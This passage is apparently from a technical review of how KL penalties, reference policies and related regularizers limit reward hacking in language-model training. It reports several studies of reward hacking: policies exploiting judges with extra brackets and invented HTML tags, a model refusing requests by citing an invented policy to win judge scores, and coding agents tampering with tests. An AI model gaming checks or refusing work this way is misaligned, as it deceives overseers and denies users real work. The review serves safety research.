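Nobody has a tractable version of this for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to endorse one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. The requests would also be frequent in long texts. If a model left 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, it would make at least one request in about 87% of 200-token replies.

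Even if the reference exactly matched the people it imitates, a KL budget would still let an agent often do things that those people rarely do.

A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a different worry about Cohen and colleagues' plan, that it works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. A second answered that if you can extrapolate past reward to a new situation, you can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. A third thought reward extrapolates further, since one might reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if no person would take the steps toward it. Cohen and colleagues largely concede the point. They expect their design to give "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, but offer no way to get the best possible performance.

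### Approximations and other ways to ask

The closest thing to a practical version is the sampling method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), which assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. The method draws a reply from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the reply, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it rejects the reply, it draws again, and after R rejections it gives no answer.

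For any set of harmful replies, the chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. With s = 1 and R = 1, each reply has the lowest probability that any model gives it. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule, except that the system declines to answer instead of asking for help. With the three hypotheses in the table, it would decline 11% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. One of three image sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its images, so choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling never returned one, and its refusal rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The test was easy, because the source that hid the numbers gave probability zero to every image but its own. Seeing no failures in 30 prompts is also consistent with a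 failure rate of up to 12%.

The method's main weakness is that even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same long text, and the overlap between their distributions can shrink exponentially with length. The method therefore works better for short or tightly specified answers. It also filters already trained models, and Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents that act over many steps.

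Prinster and colleagues' calibrated ratio cap does not need a correct set of hypotheses. Their safe policy may be a model trained on known safe actions, and the calibration data record what that model does when it runs, including anything the people would not have done. The cap therefore corrects for mistakes the model makes often enough to appear in the data. Acts with a one-in-a-million probability under the model would not appear, and those are the acts that Cohen and colleagues worry about.

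Other work studies when an agent can safely stop asking for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general any algorithm either keeps consulting its mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, both the rate of consultation and the shortfall in safety can approach zero. This assumption is similar to assuming that the mixture contains the true hypothesis. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) turns it into a simple rule, under which the agent acts when the situation is close to ones the mentor has already handled and asks otherwise.

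Ebtekar and Cohen drop the penalty for leaving the reference and use the open-mindedness that caused the problem as a safeguard. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its model allows rewards as low as −L, where L is large. The agent cannot rule out that everything will go on as usual until some simple new event, after which the reward will be −L forever. Hypotheses of this form gave the optimizer something to exploit when the reference was an imitator, but here they make the agent avoid the event. Whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a human or a trusted AI mentor takes over. If the agent otherwise expects rewards near 1 and gives probability p to getting −L forever, its value is (1 − p) − pL, which reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L at one million, a two-in-a-million chance is enough for the mentor to take over.

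The optimizing part of the agent provably never brings about an event that a short program can recognize unless a mentor has already done so. The mentors need to know a safe action in each situation, but they don't need to recognize every danger. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor by handing control to mentors at random times, less and less often.

Both results are theoretical, because the agent uses the same kind of incomputable predictor and a large L makes the performance guarantee very slow to take effect. One term of the bound on the agent's total shortfall after T steps is 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). With L at one million, this term exceeds the largest possible shortfall until T passes 2 × 10^38. Handovers also stay frequent for a long time. With γ = 0.99, the theorem's schedule has a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and about 4% around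 step one trillion.

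## Reward errors under a KL penalty: theory and language-model experiments

How well a KL penalty protects against a flawed proxy reward depends on how often the reference policy produces replies with very large reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such replies are common enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference, yet do no better than it on the true reward.

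### Rare replies with enormous scores

Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward of a reply as its true reward plus an error. The tail of a distribution is the probability of values above a high threshold t. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0 as t grows, and light otherwise. Stock-market returns have heavy tails, and the normal distribution has a light one.

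Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward is never below 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t². Its average is then 2. One reply in 100 million scores above 10,000, and those replies average 20,000. Now raise their combined probability to one in 1,000 and scale everything else down slightly. The KL divergence is

0.001 · ln( 0.001 / 0.00000001 ) + 0.999 · ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

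The average reward rises by at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and by about 20 with this tail. The true reward hardly changes, because the policy behaves differently in only one reply in 1,000. If the true reward ranges from 0 to 10, its average can change by at most 0.01.

Shifting probability to replies with even higher scores raises the average score more and adds less KL divergence. Raising the probability of replies that score above 100 million from one in 10^16 to one in 100,000 adds 0.00024 nats of KL divergence and increases the average score by 2,000.

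Other limits are much more sensitive. The chi-squared divergence in the first case is about 100. A ratio cap of 10 would keep the replies above 10,000 to at most one in 10 million, where they would add only 0.002 to the average.

The general proof follows the same recipe:

1. Choose a threshold t and a target gain c.
2. Raise the total probability of the replies that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions.
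3. The average reward then rises by at least c, in the limit of large t.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/p), where p is the reference's probability of scoring above t.

With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence needed for a gain of c shrinks to zero as t grows. With an exponential tail, p = e^(−t), ln(1/p) equals t, and a gain of c requires a divergence of about c nats however large t is.

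Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models, where the score depends only on the finished text. They multiply each reply's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, then derive the token probabilities that produce the resulting distribution.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. It divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, where r is the reward and β is the penalty weight. Here Z is infinite however large β is, so the penalized score can rise without limit and no best policy exists.

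Strictly, no real language model has this problem, because each can write only finitely many replies of limited length, and its reward therefore has a maximum. The theorem still matters in practice if rewards follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. A training run that samples two million replies, as Ziegler and colleagues' main experiments did, has about a 2% chance of producing a reply that the reference writes once in 100 million tries. Training could still reach such replies in stages, since each update makes slightly stranger replies common enough to sample. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence will both grow during training, in which case the true reward may grow too.

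They are more pessimistic about holding the divergence at a fixed budget. They imagine an AI that can adjust the true quality of its replies, how often it hacks and how extreme its hacks are. More extreme hacks use up more of the divergence budget, so the AI must either hack less often or let quality slip. Once most of the average reward comes from hacks, the AI loses much less by lowering quality.

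### When errors have light tails

Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails. If the true reward also has no upper bound, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight approaches zero.

For example, suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The penalized optimum raises the average of each by 1/β, at a KL divergence of 1/β². A divergence of 10 nats then improves the true reward by 3.2 standard deviations. The proxy rises by 6.3 in the same units, so half of its improvement is error.

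The same contrast appears when designers keep only the replies that score above a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. With the two normal distributions, about half of a high score is true reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so the average true reward of the selected replies falls back to the reference's average as the threshold rises. A very strict quantilizer would then gain nothing, although its cap would still bound the harm.

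Independence is a strong assumption, and some obvious weaker assumptions are not enough. For example, suppose the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad replies exactly, but for replies within one standard deviation of the average it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of true reward and has a light tail. But the highest scores go mostly to replies of ordinary quality with large positive errors, and however high the threshold, the average true reward of the selected replies stays below 1.

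Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a bound that needs no independence. Let h be the size of the reward error on a reply. For any positive λ,

E_π[h] ≤ (1/λ) · ( KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln E_ref[ exp(λh) ] ).

If h has a heavy tail, the last term is infinite for every λ, so the bound places no limit on the error. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best λ limits the average error at 10 nats to about 4.6, compared with 0.8 under the reference. A KL limit therefore bounds light-tailed errors, but at 10 nats it still allows the average to grow almost sixfold.

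### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other, Starling, with 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but one plot of Starling's scores on random tokens had an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

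Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 above Llama's average, and Llama's probability of writing it was around e^(−1340). A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain about 0.02 in average reward.

This is reassuring evidence about those two models, but it concerns the tail of the reward, whereas the theorem concerns the tail of the error. Two heavy-tailed quantities can add up to a light-tailed one, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unusual. They also could not search every sequence, and future rewards may come from something other than a reward model, such as money earned.

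A bounded reward removes the danger. If every reply scores between 0 and 1, a policy within 0.0105 nats of the reference can raise the average score by at most about 0.07. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probability can shift for a given KL divergence. The bound must apply to each reply. Squashing only the average reward makes the problem worse when error is heavy-tailed, because the policy soon has nearly all the reward it can get. It then does best by reducing its divergence toward zero, which also shrinks any gain in true reward toward zero.

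Bounding the reward has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Overoptimization in language models

Bounded or light-tailed rewards do not stop ordinary reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the usual way to measure it. A large gold reward model labels the data for smaller proxy models, and the policy trains on a proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward.

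This decline should not have happened if the reward errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were most likely not independent, meaning that the features the proxy overrated also made replies worse. They cannot rule out that the reward models in that study had heavy-tailed errors.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the test with newer models. Their policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of replies to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. Their proxy was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored replies from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. They had trained it on scores from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and the two agreed closely on ordinary replies (0.88 on a scale where 1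 is perfect agreement).

The experiments used KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the policies showed similar reward hacking at every weight. Heavy tails cannot be the cause, because the scores stop at 9. A more likely reason is that even the strongest penalty was weak. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1, so at a weight of 0.1, one standard deviation of reward offsets 10 nats of divergence over the whole reply. A weight of 1 might have given a different result.

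The gold judge was not a reliable measure of quality either. When the proxy judge reasoned before scoring, the proxy and gold scores both rose throughout training. But one model had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented policy that forbade them, and add a note saying the refusal was correct. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits, it replied that platform policy did not allow it to write text. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. These runs had no KL penalty, so it is unknown whether one would have suppressed such refusals, which the starting model almost never writes.

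### A penalty on sharp peaks in the reward

In other experiments the KL penalty helped a great deal, but gradient regularization helped more. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks tend to occur at sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy makes the reward collapse. They therefore subtract a multiple of the squared length of the training gradient from the reward, which steers training toward flatter regions.

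The experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the answer and its format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model replaced the correctness check, grading each reply from 1 to 5 with the right answer in view. The table gives the share of test problems that the trained policies actually solved.

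| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger model nearly stopped solving problems when a judge graded it. Unregularized policies exploited the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented this. The grading program was much harder to exploit, and with it the penalty brought no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points.

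Results on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, were similar but less dramatic. After Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method, the 3-billion-parameter model's replies beat the benchmark's reference replies 44.2% of the time without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization.

Gradient regularization has no reference policy, so it is not a soft whitelist. It assumes instead that bad rewards are sharp. Ackermann and colleagues' theory supports the method for policies over continuous actions with normally distributed noise, not for text, and they warn that it might favour a broad region where the proxy is wrong. The gradient would also be small in such a region, so its size would be a misleading warning signal.

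### Discounting rewards that could easily flip

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the KL penalty and change which rewards training trusts. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the average of its group, and its sign determines whether training makes the reply likelier or rarer. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the last layer of the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped:

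Δ = |advantage| / (distance of the reply's internal features from the group's average).

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. For two replies at a feature distance of 2, with ε = 0.1, an advantage of 0.5 gives Δ = 0.25 and a multiplier of 0.6, so training still reinforces the reply, but less. An advantage of 0.1 gives Δ = 0.05 and a multiplier of −1, so training discourages the reply.

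Ono and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the trained policy's summary to a human-written one. Standard training used GRPO without reward rescaling. BSPO is Dai and colleagues' support limit.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% |
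| Standard training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% |

The support limit did best on one model and worse than standard training on two. Its advantage in Dai and colleagues' own tests therefore seems to depend on the models and the reward. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold-model score, which favours all the trained methods.

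The Pythia 1B results in the table used a KL weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both standard training and SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than standard training. Ono and colleagues conclude that SignCert-PO and the KL penalty complement each other and that some KL penalty remains useful.

At a weight of 0.01, the gold reward under standard training peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats, far more than a useful KL limit could allow, and then declined. Wang and colleagues measured a similar pattern for nine methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, none with an explicit KL penalty in the objective, and found that the gold reward peaked between 27 and 45 nats. At 30 nats, a policy can always write replies that the reference writes once in 10 trillion tries, so a KL limit loose enough to reach the peak gold reward would also allow almost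 any hack that the reference could produce.

### Wrong answers that many prompts accept

Training can also change the amount of hacking when a hack earns no more than an honest answer. This could not happen at the exact KL-penalized optimum, where equally rewarded answers to a prompt keep their relative odds. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues studied how ordinary training departs from this result, using a problem small enough to calculate every probability exactly.

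The researchers gave 64 one-digit multiplication problems to a network with 101,706 parameters. For each problem, a checker accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the total number of accepted errors constant. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems.

When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a penalty cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0%, but individual runs ended between 2% and 56%. Tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made the share of the widely accepted answer rise by 60 percentage points, while training still suppressed the answer accepted on only one problem.

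This happens because all the problems share one set of weights. If the network answers 37 and the checker accepts it, the update makes 37 more likely on other problems too, and if the checker rejects it, the update makes 37 less likely on them. When the checker accepts an answer on most problems, most of the updates from that answer therefore raise its probability, whereas most lower it when the checker accepts it on only one problem. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each problem its own copy of the network, after which the number of problems on which the checker accepted an answer no longer mattered.

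A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference's mixture of right and wrong answers, whether that mixture is better or worse than what training would reach. When a wrong answer was accepted on one problem, raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 undid the suppression of hacks, returning their share to the reference's rate, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Part of the drop in accuracy came from learning less. At a weight of 0.3, acceptance multiplies an answer's odds by only e^(1/0.3), or about 28, so a problem that the reference solves 10% of the time rises to about 76%.

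The same mechanism affects how designers should repair a checker. Li and colleagues compared two patches that each removed 64 accepted errors, so an audit that only counted errors would have rated them equally. One patch removed a single wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removed a different wrong answer from each problem. After training, accuracy was 0.987 with the first patch and 0.909 with the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

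These models are tiny, and the researchers planted the wrong answers in the reference policy's training data. The size of the effects may not carry over to a large language model. Whether training amplified a widely accepted error also depended on the learning rate.

### Why the studies disagree

The penalty weights in these studies are hard to compare because each study measured reward differently. Li and colleagues used a pass-or-fail score, Liu and colleagues a rescaled judge's score, and Ono and colleagues the raw output of a reward model. With a penalty weight of β, a hack that scores one unit higher than an honest reply is equally common at the optimum even if the reference produces it e^(1/β) times less often. That factor is 28 at Li and colleagues' weight of 0.3, 22,000 at Liu and colleagues' strongest weight of 0.1, and about 10^43 at Ono and colleagues' 0.01.

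The penalty's effect also depends on how common the hack is under the reference. A habit such as flattery may need only a small push, while strings of brackets are improbable in an ordinary answer, so a moderate penalty can hold them back. Because prompts share the model's weights, it also matters whether the same hack works on many of them. Li and colleagues suggest this is one reason earlier work on imperfect checkers reached opposite conclusions. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), each task had its own faulty tests, and the errors that earned reward after training seemed to come from the reference. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model could edit the test file, a trick that works on every task, and training amplified it. Nobody has yet measured in either setting how widely the checkers accept the errors the model tends to make.

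Training intensity can reverse a result even when the reward and the reference stay the same. Designers who stop early may see none of the hacking that the formula for the optimum predicts. A higher learning rate or more steps moves the policy closer to that optimum, and by the end of training Liu and colleagues' policies all scored near the maximum on their training judge.

Before training, designers can sample the reference policy and count the hacks they know how to recognize, but they can't learn this way how much extra reward an unknown hack would earn.

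## Resetting, weakening or dropping the reference in training

The formulas so far assume that the reference stays the same and that the penalty stays on until training ends. But developers of reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Many of them use a tiny KL weight, replace the reference partway through training, or leave the penalty out.

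### Recipes with little or no penalty

Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, dropped the KL penalty, while Kimi K2's developers kept it. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the penalty's weight for DeepSeek-R1 as 0.001 and note that DAPO, a prominent variant of GRPO, has no KL term. Successors to these models may be trained differently.

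A weight of 0.001 is close to no penalty, because one standard deviation of GRPO's rescaled reward offsets 1,000 nats of divergence from the reference over a whole reply.

The reasons for dropping the reference penalty are mostly practical. It slows training, and it did not improve the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A model that learns to reason at length has to move away from its starting point anyway. A program that checks answers also seems harder to exploit than a learned reward model, although Beigi and colleagues' coding models did exploit such a program.

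Recipes without a KL term usually still limit each update. GRPO and its relatives compare the policy with the version that generated the latest batch of replies, and give no further credit for raising a token's probability beyond a set factor, such as 1.4. This resembles a ratio cap, but the reference is replaced with every batch, so changes can compound. A token that became 1.4 times more likely with every batch would be a million times more likely after about 41 batches.

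### Runs that collapsed

In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liao, Xie and colleagues trained small vision-language models to answer questions about rooms shown in videos. Training collapsed easily without a KL penalty, but a penalty weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. They suspect the cause of the collapse may be specific to this kind of task.

The tiny penalty did not stop reward hacking. Some replies that should have begun with observations contained an empty thinking section, which satisfied the format check. When the researchers added a reward for length, some replies included extra empty tags.

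*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a long training run at NVIDIA on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. Plain GRPO without a penalty suffered entropy collapse, in which a model soon concentrates its probability on a narrow set of replies, leaving GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. A penalty weight of 0.0001 reduced the problem, as did two other methods for keeping replies varied. The researchers add that the case for dropping the penalty often holds for raw base models, whereas their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already write coherent chains of thought.

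Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until just before its score on AIME, a competition for strong school students, began to fall, then continued from there with different weights on the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the AIME score dropped although the training reward kept rising. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the drop, while a weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving.

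Their explanation is that KL(π ‖ π_ref) does not penalize a policy much for abandoning things the reference does. A policy can therefore settle on a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided the reference already uses them. They add one correct reply from the reference to each group of training replies, so that the policy keeps training on the older solutions.

Where the penalty helped in these three cases, it did so by keeping training stable. A weight of 0.0001 can be enough for that and still be far too small to exclude a rewarded behaviour.

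### Moving the reference

As NVIDIA's run went on, the KL term was at risk of dominating the objective and shrinking the updates. The researchers therefore reset the reference by replacing it with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The run had eight stages, and the first reset came after training became unstable and continuing it made competition programming scores drop sharply.

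The final model scored 14.7 points higher than the starting model in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers inside the requested tags. In the third stage, the model began repeating its answers without ending the reply, which the researchers dealt with by changing the reward.

Resets weaken the penalty in a way that is easy to calculate. Let π_0 be the original reference, and suppose that each round of training reaches its optimum at weight β. Then

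π_1(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( r(y)/β ),

π_2(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( 2r(y)/β ),

and after k rounds, with a reset between each round and the next,

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( r(y) / (β/k) ).

Ackermann and colleagues point out that k rounds of training with weight β, resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round, have the same optimum as a single run against the original reference with weight β/k. For example, ten rounds at 0.1 lead to the same policy as one run at 0.01.

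The table applies this to the coding agent with β = 0.1, when tampering with the tests earns 0.5 more than an honest fix.

| Round | Honest fix | Tampering | Divergence from current reference | Divergence from original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 1.4 nats | 1.4 nats |
| 2 | 12.0% | 88.0% | 2.3 nats | 7.9 nats |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1 nats | 9.2 nats |

After the first reset, the reference tampers about one time in 21, so the divergence from the reference of a policy that always tampers falls from 9.2 nats to 3.1. A developer who watched only the divergence from the current reference would see it fall to 0.1 nats in the round that eliminated honest fixes.

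Resetting the reference is much less risky with pass-or-fail rewards, because equally rewarded answers keep their relative odds however often the reference moves. Repeated resets loosen a cap on the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities. With a cap of 10, three rounds allow an answer to become 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original reference. Resets do not loosen an exact support limit, because anything with zero probability under the policy also has zero probability under the next reference.

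Real training rarely reaches each optimum, and the path it takes affects the result. When Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, resets every 200 steps raised the win rate on the gold model by 8 to 16 points over a fixed KL penalty for three of four models and made almost no difference for the fourth. In one comparison, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without resets at β = 0.06 reached about the same proxy reward, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets reached a much higher gold reward. They attribute the difference to resets acting as an indirect form of gradient regularization. On general instructions, resets did better than a fixed penalty for one model size and worse for two.

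There are good engineering reasons to move the reference. Huang and colleagues found that performance deteriorated rapidly when they kept the original base model as the anchor. But a reference chosen for its score on a validation set is no longer a record of what people do, and it may not have been checked for anything else. Any hack the policy has learned by then becomes part of the reference, so the regularization no longer discourages it.

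### Staying close without a penalty

Policies may stay near their starting point even without a penalty for leaving it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning without any KL term to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using different settings, and tested how much of its earlier ability each version kept. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten far less.

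The amount forgotten correlated with the KL divergence between the original and trained models, KL(π_0 ‖ π), measured on the new task alone. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on a toy handwritten-digit problem and 71% in the language models.

The difference came from training on replies the model wrote itself. Training on the model's own correct replies, without discouraging the wrong ones, kept it about as close as GRPO did. Training on outside answers moved it much further, even when wrong answers were included as bad examples.

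Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards, training by policy gradient converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_0). The proof assumes idealized conditions, including a finite set of replies and a convex family of policies. If the family includes every policy, the result is the original model restricted to successful replies, the same filter that Li and colleagues derived for a vanishing penalty.

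Even the smallest change that earns full reward can be large. If the original model succeeds once in 100 tries, the nearest always-successful policy is 4.6 nats away. If its only successful replies on some prompt are hacks, the nearest successful policy hacks on that prompt every time. The theorem also covers only the nearest policy among those that earn full reward, so it offers no protection from a hack that earns more than an honest answer. The experiments measured lost abilities, and the researchers say they do not know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

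### What the base model could already do

A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

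Lucky guesses could produce this result, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one chain of reasoning was sound. They conclude that training makes the model find its existing solutions more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 29 problems that a model answered wrongly before training and correctly after it. The original model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. In another model, short training mostly strengthened internal features connected with formatting, such as step breaks and answer delimiters. When the grader required the right format, adding those features to the untrained model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained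 model's 17.5%. A further 2,000 steps of training did improve the reasoning, raising the score from 30.0% to 40.8% with formatting ignored.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model answer 120 AIME problems, but substituted its trained version's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy from 10.0% for the base model alone to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright" accounted for about a third of the gain. Sharpening the base model's probabilities gave no consistent improvement on these problems, so the trained model's particular choices mattered.

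*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) supports the other side with a cleaner test of novelty. It uses a programming language invented for the study and based on an old puzzle game, so its programs could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. On one family of problems, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts. Training it with a pass-or-fail reward also failed, because no reply received any reward. The researchers then trained it with a reward for the fraction of tests passed before switching to pass-or-fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

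These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues show that solutions the starting model finds within a few hundred attempts account for much of what ordinary training achieves, and Sun and colleagues show that a suitable sequence of rewards can reach further. No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a language model could never produce a solution. If Sun and colleagues sampled 128 programs for each of their 100 test problems, the 12,800 failures rule out an average success rate above roughly one in 4,300. A policy that always succeeds would then have an average KL divergence of at least 8.4 nats from the starting model.

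If training mainly amplifies what the base model does occasionally, it can also amplify an occasional hack, especially on prompts where honest attempts fail. When only one of 16 replies succeeds, GRPO's rescaling gives it an advantage of about 3.9 standard deviations, whether or not it is a hack. With 16 replies to each of 256 prompts per step, as in NVIDIA's recipe, a reply that the model writes once in a million tries appears about once every 244 steps.

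Training can still find a hack far rarer than that if partial versions earn some reward, because it can approach the hack gradually, as it did with Sun and colleagues' puzzles. Sampling the base model beforehand would give no warning. Monitoring is also harder because a few changed tokens can redirect a whole reply while most of its tokens still come from the base model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the altered 4% of tokens nearly doubled the length of the replies.

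### A penalty against emergent misalignment

KL penalties can also protect a model's good behaviour during supervised fine-tuning, including against emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from narrow training data to unrelated situations. For example, a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws may recommend self-harm in answer to an everyday question. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have reason to prevent this.

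Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested five defences on models fine-tuned with bad code, legal, medical or security data. One defence penalized KL divergence from the original, aligned model on the fine-tuning data. It was quite effective at preventing broad misalignment, and the models' answers stayed coherent.

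The penalty also restricted what customers could teach the model. Models trained with it did poorly on a synthetic arithmetic task whose correct answers differed from the original model's habits. The penalty also kept them from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the data, which the researchers consider a drawback because some such tasks are relatively harmless. Part of the protection may therefore have come from models learning less of everything. The researchers note that the penalty suppresses changes regardless of their kind.

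The best overall method mixed ordinary, well-behaved examples into the fine-tuning data, choosing those to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. It prevented most of the spread of misalignment and still let the models learn both the benign and the narrow tasks.

The KL defence was also fragile. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that a minimal amount of further training without the penalty let the misalignment generalize. They argue that this happens because general misalignment takes a smaller change to the model's weights than narrow misalignment does, and is a more stable solution. A company that relies on the penalty would therefore have to keep applying it in every later round of fine-tuning, including any that a customer runs after downloading the model.

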